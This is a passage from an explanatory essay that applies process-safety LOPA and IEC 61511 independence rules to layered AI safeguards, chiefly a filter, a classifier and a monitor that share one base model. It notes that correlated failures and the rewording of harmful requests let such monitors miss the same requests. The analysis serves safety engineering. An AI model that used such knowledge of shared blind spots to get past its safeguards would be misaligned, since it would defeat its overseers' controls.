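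*Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) cites industry experience that the logic solver still works in 99 out of 100 failures of a control function. This corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.01. If two functions each fail on 10% of demands, they fail together on about 1.08%, which is close to the 1% that independence predicts and far below the 10% under Approach A. A third such function would lower the figure to 0.20%, twice the value under independence, because the shared logic solver accounts for more of the remaining failures.

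### The limits in IEC 61511

The process industries' international standard for automatic safety systems is IEC 61511, whose second edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017. Ed Marszal, a member of the American committee that works on it, went through the relevant clauses in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. For a control system that does not itself meet the standard, the limits are:

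- A protective function can get credit for reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, so its claimed failure probability cannot be below 10%.
- If a failure in the control system started the accident, the analyst can credit only one protective function in that system.
- If something else started the accident, the analyst can credit two.
- The functions must be separate enough from each other, and from the initiating event, to support the credit claimed.

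Marszal's example is a heater in which a burner warms liquid flowing through a tube. If the flow stops, the tube can overheat and burst. The control system sounds an alarm when the tube gets too hot, and turns the burner down when the flow is low. If a pump failure stops the flow, the analyst can credit both functions and claim a hundredfold reduction in risk. If the cause is a failure of the control system's own flow control, the analyst can credit only one function. This would probably have to be the alarm, because the burner function normally relies on the same flow sensor as the failed control.

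Approach B limits the number of functions in the same way. Marszal says the committee thought allowing only one function would be too restrictive. In his own fault-tree analyses, he found that two functions sharing only the processor can reduce risk a hundredfold, but not a thousandfold.

The standard also requires companies to assess common-cause failures between protection layers, and between those layers and the control system. Companies must consider independence, diversity and physical separation. For example, two flow sensors with separate connections to a pipe can still clog at the same time because they are in the same fluid.

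The likelihood of such failures must be "sufficiently low" compared with the reliability the layers need. The clause sets no figure, and the assessment can be entirely qualitative. Creef's *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems* quotes the 2004 American edition, which has nearly the same wording. Marszal describes software in which analysts tick boxes to confirm that a layer is independent and shares no causes of failure with other layers. A tick records a judgement but gives a regulator little to check. The beta-factor scoring in the related standard IEC 61508 at least shows which design features analysts gave credit for.

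### Regulators' rules and industry standards

Regulators differ in how much legal force they give the industry standard IEC 61511 or the independence test. California has put the test into law for oil refineries. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires refineries to analyse their safeguards for every scenario that could cause a major incident, using LOPA or an equally effective method. The independent layers "shall be independent of each other and independent of initiating causes". Refineries must also determine how effective their safeguards are in combination, but the section on this analysis has no formula for safeguards that depend on each other.

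The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepts the industry standard as a way to comply with its own rule. *Compliance with PSM and ANSI/ISA-S84.01 for safety instrumented systems* (2000) is OSHA's letter to the standards body ISA about an earlier American standard. OSHA wrote that it would consider employers compliant for safety instrumented systems if they documented that they would follow the standard and met both the standard and OSHA's related requirements. It added that such letters cannot create new obligations for employers. According to *OSHA endorses ISA 84 standards for use in process*, OSHA later recognised the 2004 American version of IEC 61511 as good engineering practice.

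British companies have a general duty to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of risk, as HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* explains. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, calls the British edition of IEC 61511 "relevant good practice". Companies can also use an equivalent standard, which in some cases may be their own, according to HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*.

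HSE is less flexible about claims of independence. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the example of an operator who responds to an alarm. The response is not an independent layer if the operator relies on the control system's sensor, uses the shut-off device from another layer, or has other demands on their time. In these cases, HSE "would not accept claims for credit". By that standard, an AI company could not count a human reviewer as an independent layer if the reviewer was too busy to examine each exchange properly.

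### What the originators say has gone wrong

Bridges and colleagues think companies seldom break the independence rule on purpose. A more common problem is that analysts take failure probabilities from a published list without checking that they hold at their own plant.

For example, studies by several companies found that relief valves, which release excess pressure, themselves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But staff had mistakenly left a nearby shut-off valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite tags marking it as sealed open, and this made the relief valve useless. A 2015 CCPS book therefore sets the failure probability at 10% for relief valves with such a shut-off valve. A site can claim a lower figure if independent audits show that the error rate is below 0.5%, or if it installs a more reliable way to keep the path open. The 10% figure is thus a default that sites can rebut by meeting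 a published standard of proof, which the IEC 61511 clause on common causes lacks.

Even layers that share no equipment usually depend on the same managers and maintenance staff, so their failure rates can rise together. If poor maintenance made three layers each three times as likely to fail, the true accident frequency would be 27 times the calculated one.

Partly for this reason, Bridges and colleagues consider calculated frequencies below one accident in 10,000 years meaningless. They compare the industry's results with nuclear risk assessments, which predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. By their count, five to eight meltdowns have occurred in about 9,000 reactor-years. They give no source for three of the eight, and the count includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that American regulators never licensed. The comparison is good evidence that calculated risks can be far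 too low, but it only weakly supports a cutoff at exactly one in 10,000.

In the experience of Bridges and colleagues, however, companies tend to overestimate risk and buy safety systems they do not need. LOPA's originators expected companies to apply it to between 1% and 10% of the accident scenarios they identified, but some companies now apply it to all of them. Bridges and colleagues recommend using the results to compare ways of reducing risk, rather than trusting the absolute numbers.

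### Three AI safeguards on one base model

No process-safety standard covers AI safeguards, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a developer builds an input filter, an output classifier and a conversation monitor on the same base model. They miss 5%, 10% and 30% of harmful requests respectively, and each can block an exchange without the others. The developer tests them regularly and keeps records, so they meet the conditions of effectiveness and auditability, but they fail the condition of independence because they share a base model.

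| Treatment | Failure probability | Successes per 100,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all three | 0.15% | 150 |
| Approach B, crediting the filter and the classifier | 1% | 1,000 |
| Worst-case crediting | 5% | 5,000 |
| Approach A, crediting only the filter | 10% | 10,000 |
| Credit only the safeguard that fails most often | 30% | 30,000 |

The rows for Approaches A and B apply the IEC 61511 limit on control systems, so the filter counts as failing on 10% of requests instead of 5%. A developer with good test results for the filter would have little reason to accept that limit. The 1% figure depends on evidence that the base model rarely causes failures, and the developer in this example does not have that evidence.

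Such evidence would be hard to find. A logic solver only processes sensor readings, whereas an AI safeguard relies mostly on its base model to recognise danger. The beta factors fitted to Yang's pairs of language-model judges were between about 0.45 and 0.85, compared with about 0.01 for functions on one logic solver. At those values, two safeguards that each miss 10% of requests would both miss between 4.8% and 8.5%, whereas the figure under Approach B would be 1%.

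Checking for shared components is a useful way to reject claims that AI safeguards are independent, but a poor way to confirm them. Moving each safeguard to a different base model would remove the shared component, and an analyst might then multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities. But Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different families shared almost as many errors as models from the same family.

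The table also assumes that every harmful request is a new chance for the safeguards to fail. In a chemical plant, equipment often fails when needed because it broke unnoticed after its last test. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a layer with a 1% failure probability, annual tests and ten demands a year. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of demands gives 0.1 accidents a year, but the correct figure is 0.02, because the layer breaks only about once in 50 years. A similar correction would suit an AI filter that stops running, but not one that misjudges individual requests.

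Independence from the initiating event may be the hardest condition for AI safeguards to meet. California's definition requires that the initiating cause not affect how a layer works, which rules out an alarm that loses power in the same blackout that starts the accident. In an AI service, the initiating event is the harmful request, and its wording can also cause the filter, the classifier and the monitor to miss it. Read strictly, the condition would exclude any safeguard that a user can defeat by rewording a request. A spending cap enforced by a server could still pass, as could a rule that only verified researchers may use a model for certain work, provided that a user could not get an exception through prompting.
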